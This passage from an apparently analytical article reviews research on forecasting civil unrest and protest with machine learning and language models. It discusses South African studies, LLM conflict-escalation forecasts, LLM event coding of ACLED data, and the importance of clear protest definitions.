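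Researchers in South Africa have tried similar methods. *Forecasting Civil Unrest in South Africa Using Social Media Data* (2025) applies hybrid machine learning to protests and riots. *Uncovering influential factors of civil unrest in South Africa* uses logistic regression to identify factors such as power cuts, poor public services and wages, then compares four prediction methods. Power cuts are a plausible grievance, but the regression only shows that they are associated with unrest. Power cuts could, for example, be most common in poor areas where people have many other reasons to protest.

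The four methods were 97% to 98% accurate, but that says little if unrest was rare in the data.

*Protest events have a 'Twitter Signature'* examines #FeesMustFall, the South African student movement against university fee increases. It combines a machine-learning model with a database of protests and finds that protests have a distinctive pattern of tweets over time. To forecast protests from this pattern, researchers would have to show that the part before a protest begins is distinctive enough by itself.

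### Language models as forecasters

A large language model could in principle interpret the news, recognise a grievance and estimate the risk on its own. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on whether deaths from armed conflict in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of the 660 test cases, which covered 22 countries.

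English-language media cover these countries very unevenly. Myanmar had 0.29 news articles for each event in ACLED's records, and Israel had 64. At first the models received only the country's name and the dates, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Nemkova then repeated the test with counts of conflict events from three earlier months. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

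| Forecaster | Less-covered countries | Middle group | Most-covered countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

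Llama predicted "yes" in all 210 cases from the seven less-covered countries, which include Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan, but deaths rose that much in only 53 of them. The model apparently associated these countries with violence but could not distinguish a month of escalation from an ordinary one. GPT-4o predicted "no" in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it would have given no warning of the five escalations that occurred. Its F1 score of zero makes its performance look worse than it was, because "no" was correct 96% of the time.

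The comparison favours logistic regression, because it used the number of deaths over the latest 30 days. The language models received no recent data at first, and then older counts of events, although the question was about deaths. Nemkova accepts that better evidence might have helped them. The study therefore shows that the two language models could not forecast escalation from their training alone or with a short list of event counts. It is much weaker evidence about how well they could forecast with the week's news.

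These results also shouldn't be applied to current models, which are far more capable, or to protest, which organisers often announce in advance. The 40 questions about ACLED's counts in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* are more relevant to protest, but they are too few to compare models reliably. A better test would use several hundred questions about protest in both well-covered and less-covered countries, all about dates after the models' training ended. Every forecaster would get the same news and record of recent protests.

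### Language models as event coders

A language model can also produce event data for a statistical model. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had small language models sort each event into one of six types, such as protests, riots and battles, based on ACLED's descriptions. The events, 1,000 from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, dated from 2020 to 2024.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon |
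|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 70% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97% | 94% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97% | 96% |

The last two models did much better because Muki and Owolabi had trained them further on 81,104 African events from ACLED. All the general-purpose models did worse on Cameroon than on Nigeria. Protests were the easiest type of event to recognise, with almost no errors, which helps anyone who wants to count them.

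Raw news would be harder to classify because ACLED's researchers had already decided that each event happened and described it briefly, whereas a forecaster's software would have to find the events among repeated, vague and irrelevant articles. Adding phrases that cast doubt on the legitimacy of those involved changed up to 67% of the general-purpose models' answers for Cameroon and 34% for Nigeria. A forecaster who relied on a partisan newspaper might therefore get different event types from one who relied on a neutral newspaper, even if both newspapers covered the same events.

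### Which protests the model should count

A more accurate model can't make up for an undecided definition of protest. Halterman and Keith distinguish mistakes in applying a definition from gaps in the definition, and better language models reduce only the mistakes. Human coders tend to expose the gaps by asking whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, whereas a language model told only to label articles as protest or not will produce plausible answers without exposing these gaps.

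Halterman and Keith simulated data in which peaceful protests had a small positive effect on some outcome, such as the opposition's vote, and violent events had a strong negative effect. They labelled the events using instructions that didn't mention violence. The estimated effect of peaceful protest was wrong however accurate the labels were, and greater accuracy only made the wrong estimate more precise. Checking the labels against 1,000 expert ones didn't help, because the experts had followed the same incomplete instructions.

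With a complete definition of protest, a small hand-coded sample can correct a model's errors. For example, a language model might label 12% of 10,000 articles as protest reports. In a random sample of 500 drawn from all 10,000, it labels 13% while human coders label 10%. The model's share is three points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the articles is 9%. This works well for an overall share, but a forecaster of daily protests needs to know which articles the model got wrong, and the correction doesn't identify them.

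A vague definition of protest would also make the counts inconsistent whenever a forecaster switched to a newer language model to code articles. If the old model counted strikes as protests and the new one did not, the number of recorded protests would fall at the switch, and a statistical model would treat the fall as a real decline in unrest. The forecaster can avoid this by writing down whether strikes count and recoding all the old articles with the new model.
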